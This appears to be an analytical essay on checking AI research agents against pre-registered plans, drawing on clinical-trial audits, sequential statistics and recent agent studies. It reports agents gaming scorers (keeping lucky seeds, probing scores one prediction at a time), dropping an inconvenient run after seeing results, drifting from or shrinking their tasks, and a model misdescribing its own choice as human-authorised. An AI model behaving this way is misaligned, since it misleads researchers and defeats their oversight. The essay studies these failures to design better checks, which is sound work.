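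GPT-6 Astra both judged the benchmark and got its best results, but the experts saw none of its papers, so their answers can't show whether it graded its own papers too generously. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded a sample with another company's model, that model passed twice as many submissions on integrity, so the choice of judge matters. For a study like the one on honesty, it would be sensible to use a judge from a different company than the executor and to leave as few questions as possible to the judge.

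### How often people check human research

People rarely compare human studies with their plans. Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud surveyed 676 people who had recently reviewed a clinical trial for a medical journal (*Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, 2013). Only about a third had looked at the trial's entry in the registry. Most of the others said the entry was difficult or inconvenient to get to. Reviewers who found discrepancies usually mentioned them in their review.

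Giving reviewers the planned outcome doesn't seem to help much. In *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*, Jones, Adams and colleagues tested this with 419 manuscripts at 13 medical journals. In one phase of the study, reviewers received a sheet with the registered primary outcome. Of the papers that the journals went on to publish, 40% reported an outcome that matched a clear registration made in advance, compared with 38% when reviewers received no sheet. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit, but it suggests that no one will check a report against the plan provided with it unless that is someone's job.

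Checks of finished work against its plan can find many discrepancies. For *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues examined every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. They counted a changed outcome as correct if the paper disclosed the change, and still found discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying that these were new.

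Discrepancies are still common in newer trials. *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, by Cristea, Naudet and colleagues, examined a random sample of 130 trials published in 2024. Of the 69 trials registered in advance, 24 reported a primary outcome that differed from the registered one.

Psychology has similar problems. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, looked at 27 studies that had earned a pre-registration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Two followed their plans completely and one disclosed all its deviations. The other 24 each had at least one undisclosed deviation, most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the exclusion of data (12 studies). Claesen and colleagues had started with 38 plans but set 11 aside because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan or because the plan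 lacked basic details.

One of their examples shows how the executor in the honesty study should have handled its "unstable" run. The psychologists had excluded four participants who clearly hadn't followed the instructions, although the plan contained no such rule. They disclosed the exclusion and reported that including the four changed none of the results. The executor also disclosed its exclusion, but it did not report the result with the run included, which would have shown readers that the conclusion depended on the exclusion.

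A discrepancy may go uncorrected even after someone finds it. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. Two of the five journals rejected every letter. A researcher who checks an agent's work has much more power, because she can refuse to accept the report until it is correct.

Problems are easier to fix before publication. In *Discrepancy review* (2022), the TARG Meta-Research Group tested whether journals could give one reviewer the specific task of comparing a manuscript with its registration. This was a feasibility study of 21 manuscripts with no control group, so it can't show how much the reviews improved the papers. For the 12 manuscripts that were later published, authors fully addressed 31 of the reviewers' 59 comments and partly addressed another 10. Most of the ignored comments were on three of these manuscripts.

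The reviewers began with a form covering 18 aspects of each study. It worked badly, mainly because the registrations were too vague for such detailed questions, and two people filling it in often disagreed. They agreed more in their written reports, at least on the serious discrepancies, so the group switched to eight broader questions. A plan written for an AI agent should be precise enough for the longer form, since the agent needs a precise plan to carry out the work anyway.

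### How much time the check takes

The TARG group also timed its reviewers. They took a median of three and a half hours to compare a manuscript with a plan on the Open Science Framework using the longer form, and 50 minutes using the eight questions. For clinical trials, which have shorter and more standardised registrations, the median fell from 105 minutes to 28.

Goldacre and colleagues took one to seven hours to check each trial. Their procedure was unusually careful, with one researcher extracting the outcomes, a second checking them and a senior colleague rechecking everything. They know of only two errors among the 756 discrepancies they reported.

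These times are for comparing documents. An agent's execution record is far larger, and nobody could check all of it by hand. Reading the 10,000 answers in the honesty study at ten seconds each would take about 28 hours. A random sample of 200 would take just over half an hour and would probably be enough to notice if the labels were badly wrong.

In *Into the Unknown*, automated grading took about 28 minutes per submission, while the agents took more than 14 hours to produce one. But a person still has to write the checker, review the items the judge graded inconsistently and decide how much each deviation matters.

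At a rough guess, writing and testing the checker for the honesty study would take half a day, and going through the checker's results, reading a sample of answers and examining the excluded run would take about two more hours. Later studies with a similar plan could reuse most of the checker, so each might take the researcher only the two hours. If the agent completed ten such studies a week, she would spend half of her working week checking them.

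## Changing the plan while the work is under way

Experiments rarely go exactly to plan. In the honesty study, a run might crash twice, although the plan only covers the first crash. The baseline models might deceive on just 3% of the prompts, which would make a fall of 5 percentage points impossible. The judge model might label evasive answers as denials, although the researcher assumed it could tell them apart. Or the first few models might behave so strangely that a different comparison seems more interesting than the planned one.

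Someone has to be able to change the plan, or the executor will have to finish an experiment that everyone knows is broken. But if the executor can change the plan freely, it can move the threshold or drop a run after seeing the results, and checking the work against the plan then shows only that the executor did what it decided to do. Leaving changes to the executor's judgment is risky because some agents already reduce the scope of their work without permission or carry on past problems they should fix.

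Human researchers often depart from their plans too, as the audits of psychology studies and clinical trials showed. In another audit, Clayson's team found that only 15 of 92 published papers had fully followed their registered plans (described in The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*).

A plan can allow for changes and still be used to check the work. It can include branches for problems the researcher foresees, let a person approve amendments, use statistics that stay valid when someone looks at the results early, or defer the change to a new plan with new data.

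### Branches written in advance

The easiest change to make is one that the plan already contains. For example, the researcher could prepare a harder set of test prompts and write, "If the baseline models deceive on fewer than 10% of the development prompts, use the harder set." The executor then has nothing to decide, and a program can check whether the executor used the right set.

The condition for a branch must not depend on how well the honesty training worked. The baseline rate on development prompts is safe to use because no honesty-trained model influences it. A branch such as "if the fall is less than 5 points, try the harder set" would allow the claim to be tested again after it failed the first time. If the training does nothing and the two attempts are independent, the second attempt roughly doubles the chance of a false success, from 2.4% to 4.7%.

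When several analyses are equally defensible, the plan can require all of them. The stability check in *CONFIRM* runs 24 versions of an analysis, one for each combination of head size (included or omitted), scanning site (included or omitted), three ways of treating outliers and two kinds of statistical model. A version that fails to run counts against the claim, so an agent can't get rid of an inconvenient version by letting it crash. In the honesty study, the researcher could require a fall of 5 points both with and without refusals in the denominator.

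### Amendments that a person approves

Branches don't help with problems nobody foresaw. When one arises, the executor should pause and tell the researcher in a short request what it wants to change, why, and which results already exist. If she agrees, she adds a dated amendment and freezes it as she froze the plan.

She then has to judge how the change affects the test. Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, argues that researchers should ask how a deviation affects the validity of the conclusion and the severity of the test, rather than treat every deviation as a problem. A test is severe if a claim would probably fail it when false and pass it when true. A deviation can make the test more or less severe, and it can also make the conclusion more valid.

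Lakens discusses five situations that can lead researchers to change a plan: unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing information, violations of untested assumptions, and the failure of an auxiliary hypothesis (something the test relies on but isn't meant to test). The honesty study's auxiliary hypothesis is that the small model understands the facts it is supposed to hide. If the model often misreads them, many of its false answers will be mistakes rather than lies, and replacing the prompts it misreads would make the study a better test of deception.

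Changing the plan can weaken the test if the researcher has already seen the results. Suppose she discovers, before any model has answered a test prompt, that the judge mislabels evasive answers. Correcting the judge's instructions makes the labels more accurate without favouring the claim. But suppose she discovers the problem after seeing a fall of 4.6 points, and the corrected labels give a fall of 5.3. The new labels may still be more accurate, but the test is less severe, because she might never have looked for labelling errors if the first result had been 5.3. She also cannot calculate the false-positive rate of a procedure that lets her change something if the result looks wrong. She should at least report both results.

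Evidence of when a plan changed is helpful. The Meta-Research Center's *Multi-Stage Registration* describes a fictional researcher who recruits extra participants and removes some data before he analyses anything. His changes weren't opportunistic, but readers have only his word for that. The article proposes registering a study in stages, to document when, why and how the plan changes. For an AI agent, the stages could be training the models, collecting their answers, labelling the answers and calculating the result. The researcher could freeze the output of each stage before the next begins, so that an amendment could alter only the stages still to come.

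The executor could have used this procedure for its "unstable" run. Suppose the fifth honesty model's training loss, a measure of its errors during training, had jumped halfway through and stayed high. The executor could have reported this before running any test prompts on the model. The researcher could then have looked at the loss curves of all ten runs, with the arm names hidden, and set a limit above which a run counts as failed. The executor would then have applied the limit to both arms and replaced any failed run with one using the next unused seed, so that each arm still had five runs.

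Even this amendment changes the claim a little, because it would cover only training runs that go well. If honesty training itself makes runs fail, leaving those runs out hides a drawback of the training. The report should therefore give the number of failed runs in each arm and present their results separately.

In the actual story, the executor left the run out after it knew the result. The researcher can't fix that with an amendment, so the claim remains unsupported regardless of the loss curve.

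### Looking at the results early

Another common request is to stop early, or to continue a little longer. Suppose the executor trains one pair of models at a time, one in each arm, and stops as soon as the average fall reaches 5 points. It trains at most five pairs. If honesty training does nothing, the chance of a false success is about 24%, ten times the 2.4% for a single look after all five pairs. (This uses the same made-up variation between seeds as before. Most of the increase comes from the first look, when one pair decides.)

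Doctors running a clinical trial need to look at the results before it is over, because half of their patients may be getting the worse treatment. But testing at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end gives a false positive about 8% of the time when the treatments don't differ. The standard solution is alpha spending, in which the investigators decide in advance how much of a total 5% false positive rate to allow at each look.

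Investigators who accept a 5% chance of a false positive overall might use 1% at a look halfway through the trial and keep 4% for the end. The trial then stops early only if p is 0.01 or less. If it continues, the threshold at the end is about 0.045, which is higher than 0.04 because the final test includes the data from the first, so some of their false positives coincide. Many trials are stricter early on and use thresholds of about 0.005 and 0.048. An alpha-spending function extends this to any number of looks by stating how much of the 5% the investigators may have used by each point in the trial. They can add or move a look, as long as the results don't influence when they look.

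An independent committee usually reviews a trial's interim results and tells the people running the trial whether to continue, without showing them the results. In an AI experiment, a frozen program could do this job by reading the labels and returning only "stop" or "continue".

Alpha spending covers repeated tests of one comparison as the data accumulate. POPPER, the system described in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), tests a hypothesis with a different experiment each time. The hypothesis might be "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", a protein that immune cells use to signal. One agent proposes an experiment that should find nothing if the hypothesis is false, a language model checks that it is relevant, and another agent runs it and returns a p-value.

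POPPER then converts each p-value into an e-value, a number that is never negative and that averages at most 1 when there is nothing to find. The formula is

e = κ × p^(κ−1),

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5 this is 0.5/√p, so a small p-value gives a large e-value. The system multiplies the e-values together and accepts the hypothesis when the product reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level.

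The method works like betting in a casino with fair odds. A gambler who starts with one dollar and stakes all her money on every bet has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. This holds even if she picks each game after seeing how the last one went and leaves whenever she likes. Similarly, the agent can choose its next experiment based on earlier results, and stop whenever it likes, without raising the false-positive rate above 5%.

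Huang and colleagues give an example with four rounds. The e-values below follow from their formula with κ = 0.5.

| Round | What the experiment looks for | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical binding between ZAP70 and proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Correlated activity of ZAP70 and the pathway's genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
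| 3 | Effects of common genetic variants on the pathway | none (failed) | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | Links between rare ZAP70 variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The product passes 20 in the fourth round, so POPPER accepts the hypothesis. The published total of 30.78 implies that the failed round counted as 0.5. Ignoring that round would give about 61.5. Because of this flexibility, a single experiment needs stronger evidence to pass. An experiment with p = 0.05 gives an e-value of only 2.2, and it would need p ≤ 0.000625 to reach 20 alone. Two experiments with p = 0.01 are enough, since 5 × 5 = 25.

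The guarantee also depends on two conditions that may not hold. The agent must choose each experiment without seeing the data that will test it, and each experiment must test for an effect that would be absent if the hypothesis were false. The second round may not meet the second condition, because ZAP70 and the interleukin-2 pathway are both active in immune cells, so their activity could be correlated across tissues even if neither affected the other. Huang and colleagues rely on language models to catch such problems and say that this meets the condition only approximately. They report good control of false positives across six fields, and results comparable to those of nine human experts in about a tenth of the time.

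In the honesty study, each new round would need newly trained models as well as new prompts. If the five honesty-trained models came out unusually truthful by chance, they would probably look truthful on every set of prompts.

### A new plan and new data

When the results suggest the change, it is safest to keep the original verdict and write another plan. *CONFIRM* automates this. After a claim fails one of its gates, a language model may propose revised plans. Each revision gets its own verdict, and the original claim stays withheld.

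A program rejects any revision that changes the research question, the groups or predictor being compared, the expected direction, the datasets or the thresholds for passing. A revision also can't drop a variable that the original analysis adjusted for. The model may adjust for an additional confounder, look at a subgroup, choose a related measure from the same kind of scan, or test a pattern across the brain.

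That still leaves plenty of room to search for a lucky result, so every attempt raises the penalty. The number of tests that a revision has to pay for in round r is

M_eff = max(M_declared, M₀ + H_r),

where M_declared is the number of tests the revision declares, M₀ is the number in the original plan, and H_r is the number of different hypotheses tried so far. Suppose the original plan declared one test and the model tries four revisions in the first round. The threshold is then 0.05/5 = 0.01, and a revision with p = 0.006 passes for the time being. If the model tries eight more hypotheses in later rounds, the final threshold is 0.05/13 ≈ 0.0038, and the same revision fails when the program rechecks it.

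A revision that passes counts only as exploratory. The system freezes it and tests it on holdout data not used in the search. Wei and colleagues tried this on 215 withheld claims, with up to three rounds of five revisions each. When the model was told only that a claim had failed, it found 49 revisions that passed every gate, and 7% of those tested on holdout data passed again. When it critiqued its own work, it found 54, and 9% of those tested passed again. When it was told which gates had failed and what it had to keep fixed, it found 70, and 17% of those tested passed again.

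Even with the best feedback, about five in six of the revisions that survived the growing penalty failed on new data. Small samples probably caused some of these failures. They also made many of the unrevised claims fail their reruns. But the penalty is based on the number of hypotheses the model tried, and it can't fully account for how earlier failures guided the model's choices. Testing on data that nobody used in the search avoids that problem.

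One of the successful revisions is an example of a good amendment. The original claim was that older people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. *CONFIRM* withheld it because the measurements came from four versions of the image-processing software, and which version was used was associated with the person's age. The model proposed three revisions, all adjusting for the software version. The validator rejected one for restricting the study to a subgroup that wasn't allowed. The other two passed on both the search data and the holdout data, while the original claim did not pass on the holdout data.

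The researcher in the honesty study can do the same on a smaller scale. If she suspects that unstable training hid a real effect, she can write a new plan with a limit on the training loss and ten seeds per arm. The executor then trains 20 new models and tests them on held-out prompts. If those models show a fall of 5 points or more, she has good evidence for the new claim.

### One study and its seven deviations

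In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) openly describes how a plan changed during a study of AI agents. Kassis is affiliated with K-Dense, a company that publishes 503 long instruction files, each describing how people in a particular scientific profession work. He tested whether the matching file helps the model Gemini 3.8 Flash answer scientific questions.

He compared the matching file with four alternatives on 4,531 questions from nine benchmark tasks. One alternative was the single sentence "You are a helpful assistant." Accuracy averaged 0.6 percentage points lower with the file, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.5 to +0.2. Agents with software tools also attempted 60 bioinformatics problems, three times each with and without the file. They solved 46.7% with it and 56.7% without it. The gap arose mostly because agents with the long file ran out of time or tokens (units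 of text) more often.

Kassis wrote his analysis plan in a file on his own computer. The file's timestamp is 14:20 on 4 September 2026, about 35 minutes before the first main run. He did not commit it to version control until the following morning, after the original set of runs.

An appendix lists seven main deviations. Some were forced on him. The provider rejected the reasoning settings he had planned to compare, and charges at twice the expected rate made him postpone the repeat runs. He also added retries after provider errors, a stricter time limit for agents that hung, and extra summary statistics, and he corrected three faults in the scoring programs. Those corrections moved the difference for the tool-using agents from −9.4 to −10.0 points, which is not an important change.

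One deviation did affect a headline claim. The plan called for estimating uncertainty by resampling whole topics, but Kassis switched to single questions where a benchmark had fewer than eight topics. On a climate benchmark, the instruction file raised accuracy by 0.9 points. The interval under the new method runs from −0.9 to +2.7, so the paper can say that no benchmark shows a clear improvement. Under the planned method, it would have run from +0.3 to +1.9, which is a clear improvement. (One of the biology tasks would have shown a clear decline.)

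The switch was probably right, because resampling a handful of topics gives unreliable intervals, and a separate significance test found no improvement on the climate benchmark either. Lakens would say that this sort of deviation can make a conclusion more valid. But readers can't tell whether Kassis chose the new method before or after he saw the old method's interval. He printed both intervals, so they can at least see what difference the switch made.

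Readers can't verify much else. The instruction files are public, but the evaluation code, the sampled questions, the raw answers and the agents' transcripts are not. The plan has no outside timestamp, and nothing public shows what it contained before the runs began. Readers also can't be sure the list of deviations is complete. The main text says the appendix lists "every deviation", but the appendix lists only the "principal" ones and refers to a private log for the rest.

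Readers still have some reason to trust the account, because the results are bad for K-Dense's own product and someone changing the plan to skew the results would more likely have skewed them in the product's favor. Readers wouldn't have to rely on that argument if an outside party had timestamped the plan before the first run and K-Dense had published the plan and log afterwards.

### Who notices that a plan should change

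An approval procedure only works if someone notices that the plan needs changing. *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this. Over about six months, senior researchers supervised AI agents on 26 projects in six scientific fields, and the paper turns the occasions when they overruled an agent's plan into 248 test cases. In each case, a model sees the project's files as they were before the correction and has to choose the better of two plans, the agent's original and the human-corrected version. The plans are shown in random order or in both orders.

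They sorted the cases by the kind of judgment involved. A case can belong to more than one category.

| Judgment | Cases | What the agent got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 123 | It started expensive runs before basic checks, or ran experiments too small to answer the question. |
| Focus | 122 | Its experiment would not have answered the project's question. |
| Anomaly awareness | 88 | It overlooked suspicious results that called for a check. |
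| Adapting | 65 | It kept to its approach after results had shown what to change. |
| Evidence sufficiency | 47 | It declared success or failure too early. |
| Repetition | 4 | It repeated work whose answer it already had. |

Guessing would give 50%. Most of the models did worse when they could read the project's files:

| Who chose | Correct with the project files | Correct with only the two plans |
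|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.5% | 63.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.9% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.1% | 46.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.1% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.2% | 55.8% |
| Researchers new to the projects | 73.4% | not tested |

The human scores come from 13 PhD students and postdocs, who had an AI assistant to explain the files. Giving the models more time to reason raised the best score only to 63.5%. Asking them to reconsider didn't reliably help either. Across all five models, a second round of reconsideration corrected 264 wrong answers and made 305 right answers wrong.

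These scores don't show how often models judge research plans correctly in general, because Sun and colleagues chose cases on which the models' answers had varied, which excluded those that were easy for every model. They didn't select cases by how people answered, so the gap between people and models may look larger than it is. The "correct" plan is a senior researcher's correction, which Grok 4.6 wrote up using information about how the project later went.

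In one case, an agent asked to amend the plan after a small language model scored zero on 480 programming problems. According to a note in the project files, earlier checks had ruled out a fault in the scoring, so the agent proposed moving to a larger model. The senior researcher refused. An audit later found that the scoring program had never extracted the answers from the model's text, and rescoring produced 70 correct answers. Claude Opus 5 read the same note and sided with the agent in one of its answers.

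In the other case, an agent had fixed four of a cloth simulation's six settings at zero in all its earlier runs. Nobody had told it to, but Claude Opus 5 described the choice as a "standing, human-authorized restriction". An executor could similarly defend its own earlier decisions as part of the plan, which is another reason to mark which rules in a plan a person chose.

Sun and colleagues had to create the dataset because their agents kept needing help, and OpenAI's figures suggest that this is common. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human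 intervention. OpenAI doesn't say what the interventions were, so some may have been one-line clarifications and others may have saved a failing task. An AI classifier decided which tasks counted as successful.

### What approvals cost

The senior researchers in *Sci∏vot* reviewed their projects several times a day, which is close to ordinary supervision. A written plan is supposed to save that time. Checking ten studies a week already takes about half of the researcher's time. If she also gets four requests per study and each takes 15 minutes, the total rises to three-quarters. Processors may also sit idle overnight while the executor waits for an answer. Someone who approves 40 amendments a week will probably start approving them without much thought.

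She can reduce the number of requests by deciding in advance which ones need her. Before any test answers exist, the executor can make changes that affect both arms equally, and she can review them together at the end of the day. Once test answers exist, she can refuse all changes by default and leave them to a new plan. For the honesty study, that would require at most ten more small training runs. When a single run takes weeks, it makes more sense for her to spend time reviewing amendments.

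If the same request keeps coming up, she can write it into the next plan as a branch. But a plan with a branch for every contingency would be harder to follow. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which models followed instructions less reliably as the number of instructions grew. In the bioinformatics part of *Scientific Agents*, agents with the long instruction file hit a time or token limit in 88 of 180 attempts, compared with 61 for agents without it. Those files described whole professions, so a plan for one experiment should do less harm, but every branch still takes up some of the executor's attention.

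## Research that cannot be planned in advance

In the invented honesty study, one of the five models with honesty training deceived on 32% of the prompts, more than any model without it. The researcher wants to know why, but she can't write a plan for finding out, because she doesn't yet know what to test.

Suppose she gives the question to an agent. The agent reads the model's false answers and notices that most of them come from prompts in which the model plays a salesperson, which gives it something to measure. It then compares the training logs of the five runs and sees that in the fifth, nearly all the examples of honest sales conversations happened to come first, so it hypothesizes that later training overwrote them. The researcher couldn't have written down either the measure or the hypothesis on the first day, and if the false answers had mostly been about medicine, the agent would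 have looked at something else.

In theory, a plan could list every route the work might take. But if each experiment has four possible outcomes that call for different next steps, a plan for five experiments in a row has to describe

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341

experiments, of which the agent will run five. The researcher would also have to foresee all the outcomes.

### The dispute among psychologists

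Psychologists have argued for years about whether pre-registration helps this kind of work. *Don't Interfere with my Art* traces one round of the argument to a conference in New Orleans, where Rich Shiffrin spoke against pre-registration and some speakers suggested that it does little for people who build models by exploring. Shiffrin later co-wrote a critique with Szollosi, Navarro and four others, with the working title "Preregistration is redundant, at best".

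The published version, *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, rejects the claims that pre-registration solves statistical problems, such as false positives from running many tests, and that it makes people think harder about their theories. Szollosi and the other critics argue that a test is only as informative as the match between the statistical model and the theory behind it, and that writing a plan does not improve a poor match.

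Their point applies to the honesty study. The trained models may deceive less because they have learned to tell the truth, or only to repeat whatever facts the prompt contains. Both theories predict less deception on the 1,000 prompts, so a fall of 5 points can't show which is right, however carefully the researcher registers the prediction. She needs to think of a case where the theories predict different results, such as a question about something the model already knows, with the fact left out of the prompt.

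Coming up with such cases takes exploration. The Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science needs theory development before preregistration* stresses that this means exploring ideas as well as data. An explanation may fit toy problems in the lab but fail on realistic ones, like a calculator that can multiply 2 by 50 but not 86 by 27.

Defenders of pre-registration answer that researchers may still explore, as long as they label it as exploration. *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* says that a plan separates planned from unplanned research by reducing the flexibility that researchers use without noticing. A reader commenting on *Preregistration is a floor, not a ceiling* (2024) gives the example of Alexander Fleming, who admitted that his famous finding was an accident and then pursued it. *Why preregistration is not redundant* (2019) defends pre-registration more modestly, as harm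 reduction. *When Hypothesis Preregistration Feeds Into Theory Development* suggests that registering hypotheses could even stimulate theory.

Some defenders of preregistration have little patience left for its critics. In slides for a talk, Lakens (2025) quotes a colleague's view that most of the criticism is "half-baked", and adds that the critics contradict each other.

Critics still dispute the case for pre-registration. Feest and Devezer (2025) point out that this case usually assumes exploratory analysis is harmless once labelled, and that recent philosophical work has made the case against HARKing look less clear-cut. Rubin and Donkin (2022) go further in *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*. Defenders say that when theories are weak, protected statistical tests at least provide reliable facts for later theories to explain. Donkin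 and Szollosi list this as a point of difference in *Unpacking the Disagreement*.

In *Paths in strange spaces*, Navarro finds little justification for pre-registration as a cure for p-hacking, but a stronger case for it as one of many ways for scientists to document their projects.

The critics seem right that a plan won't supply an AI agent's ideas. But in alignment research there is little reason to share their confidence that good theory takes care of the statistics, because theories are mostly weak and an agent can run hundreds of tests in a week. The defenders' answer is also incomplete, because "exploratory" accurately describes both a result that an agent found on its third attempt and one that it found on its six-hundredth. Readers should treat these very differently, so they also need the number of attempts, which a complete log can provide.

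### Fixing the score and the log

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) fixes the score and the log in advance and leaves the method open. Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, adapted Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, an open-source program in which an agent repeatedly edits code and keeps the edits that improve a score.

The protocol needs four files. A written contract of about 835 words gives the agent its goal, its rules and a budget of roughly 200 experiments. An evaluator, which the agent may not change, holds the data and computes the score. The agent may edit only one script. After each edit it runs the evaluator, keeps the new version if the score has improved and otherwise restores the old one. It records every attempt in a log as kept, discarded or crashed. Shin compares the split between a fixed design and an editable script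 to an economist's pre-analysis plan, except that here the attempts are recorded automatically.

Shin tested the protocol on a problem left open in a 2019 paper with Francis Diebold. The task is to combine 23 forecasts of economic growth in the euro area into a better one. A simple average is known to be hard to beat. Diebold and Shin's method selects some of the forecasters and pulls their weights toward equality. The method has two settings, and in 2019 they found the best values only with hindsight. The agent had to find a rule for choosing those values from past data alone.

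Three separate searches ran 661 experiments on data up to 2016. Shin added the 2017 to 2025 data only after the searches had ended, and scored each final method on it once. The table gives the typical forecast error as a fraction of the simple average's error, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

| Method | Experiments | Search data | Holdout data | Holdout data without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
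| Run 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |
| Best average of up to six forecasters (2019 paper) | – | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.932 |

Run 2 cut the error by almost half on the search data and by 19% on the holdout data. Run 3 beat Run 1 on the search data but did worse than the simple average on the holdout data. Nobody could have told from the search scores alone which of the three runs would fail.

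Both successes are uncertain. The holdout period has only 36 quarters, and neither improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Run 1 and 0.13 for Run 2). The language model may also have had information about the economy after 2016, as Shin points out.

According to the log, the agents also drifted from their task. The contract prohibited combining the 2019 method with others, but it also encouraged "more radical approaches" if progress stalled. Runs 1 and 2 moved on to different ways of combining forecasts. Run 3 stayed closest to the question, but it also ended up blending in another method, and it was the only run that failed on new data. So the agents found two promising forecasting methods without really answering Shin's question. That hardly matters to someone who wants good forecasts, but it would matter in the honesty study, where an agent told to lower the deception score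 might do it by training the model to refuse.

A single test on new data is essential here because a long search finds flattering noise. Suppose an agent tries 200 versions of honesty training, none of which does anything, and trains one model with each. With the variation between seeds assumed earlier, a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of the 200 will on average look about

2.75 × 4 = 11 points

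better than the baseline. (The factor 2.75 is the expected maximum of 200 draws from a standard normal distribution.) New prompts alone wouldn't expose this, so the researcher has to retrain the winning version with new seeds.

### Freezing one prediction at a time

*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) requires its agents to state what they expect to happen, which Shin's protocol does not, but still leaves the direction of the research open. The agents study how a simulated four-legged robot can find its way through obstacles, especially when there are more obstacles than in training.

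Each experiment has a card. Before training starts, an agent writes down the reason for the experiment, the expected result and the outcome that would count against it. These entries cannot change once the experiment runs. Afterwards, the agents add the result, an interpretation and the next open question, which leads to the next card.

One line of experiments shows why nobody could have planned the whole sequence. The robot's navigation program learns by imitating an expert program. In the first experiment, a change meant to make its behaviour more consistent did so by making it react less to obstacles, and the agents recorded the prediction as falsified. The second experiment, which gave the program more capacity and more incentive to avoid obstacles, also failed. The agents then found that the expert had never moved sideways in about 8.65 million recorded steps, so the program had no sidestepping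 to imitate. For the third experiment, they produced new demonstrations with sidestepping and braking. The robot scored 91 out of 100, up from 79 for the version they had started from, and this was the best of the trained programs in the study.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system with and without a component that stored a researcher's preferences about what is worth studying. Agents completed 27 experiments in each version and marked their own hypothesis as falsified in 20 of them in one version and 19 in the other. In one case, an agent recorded an improvement of 2.6 points as a failure because the card had required 3, whereas an agent selecting only for a higher score would have kept the change.

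Zhang and colleagues conclude that the structure alone prevents drift. An earlier system without cards had drifted toward small refinements of its best result. But both versions in the new comparison used cards, so the comparison doesn't test what the cards contribute. The study also covers only one simulated problem. Even so, a card takes very little work to write, and it gives a later reader something to check at every step of an open-ended search.

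### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic's two studies from 2026 are the largest tests so far of free exploration in alignment research. In the first, by Wen and colleagues, a weak model judged which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and nine agents had to train a model about eight times as large from those unreliable judgments. Human researchers had scored 0.23 on this task, and the agents raised the score to 0.97. The agents' 800 hours of work cost about $18,000.

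Wen and colleagues first tried a fixed workflow of proposing an idea, planning it, writing the code, running a small test and then a full one, and analysing the result. Agents that followed it rushed into full training even when an idea rested on an untested assumption. Agents without the workflow first checked the assumption with a small experiment. This observation comes from development notes rather than a controlled experiment, but it plausibly explains how a plan can hinder research.

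Agents improved faster and reached a higher score when each started with a different broad direction, because otherwise they soon settled on a few similar approaches. But detailed ideas that Claude had generated in advance made the results much worse.

The agents never saw the correct answers to the test, but they could send predictions to a scorer outside their workspace as often as they liked, and they found ways to exploit it. Some trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation. Others worked out the answers to individual questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score went up. On a separate set of programming problems, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours.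 Under more practical limits, the agents just used their submissions more carefully.

An evaluator that the agent can't edit is not enough, because each score reveals a little about the test data, and after hundreds of scores those data have effectively become training data. Shin avoided this by scoring against the holdout data only once.

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, has better protection. It covers ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and harmful answers to disguised requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and training for each method they proposed ran for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

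The score combined three to five tests by taking the geometric mean of the improvements. A method that closes half of the gap to a perfect score on two tests and none of it on a third gets

(0.5 × 0.5 × 0)^(1/3) = 0,

so an agent can't succeed by concentrating on the easiest test. The agents knew which tests counted toward the score but never saw the questions, and they were not told about one further test at all.

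Before each run, the agent also wrote a short paper explaining the method and the reasons for it, without results. The system froze this paper and reused it word for word when the score arrived. One automated monitor checked the code for forbidden data. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two differed or if the paper left out something a reader would need. This is a small conformance check, applied to each of many methods that nobody had thought of when the study began.

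For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The automated search for cheating flagged 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method in the hope of a lucky score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

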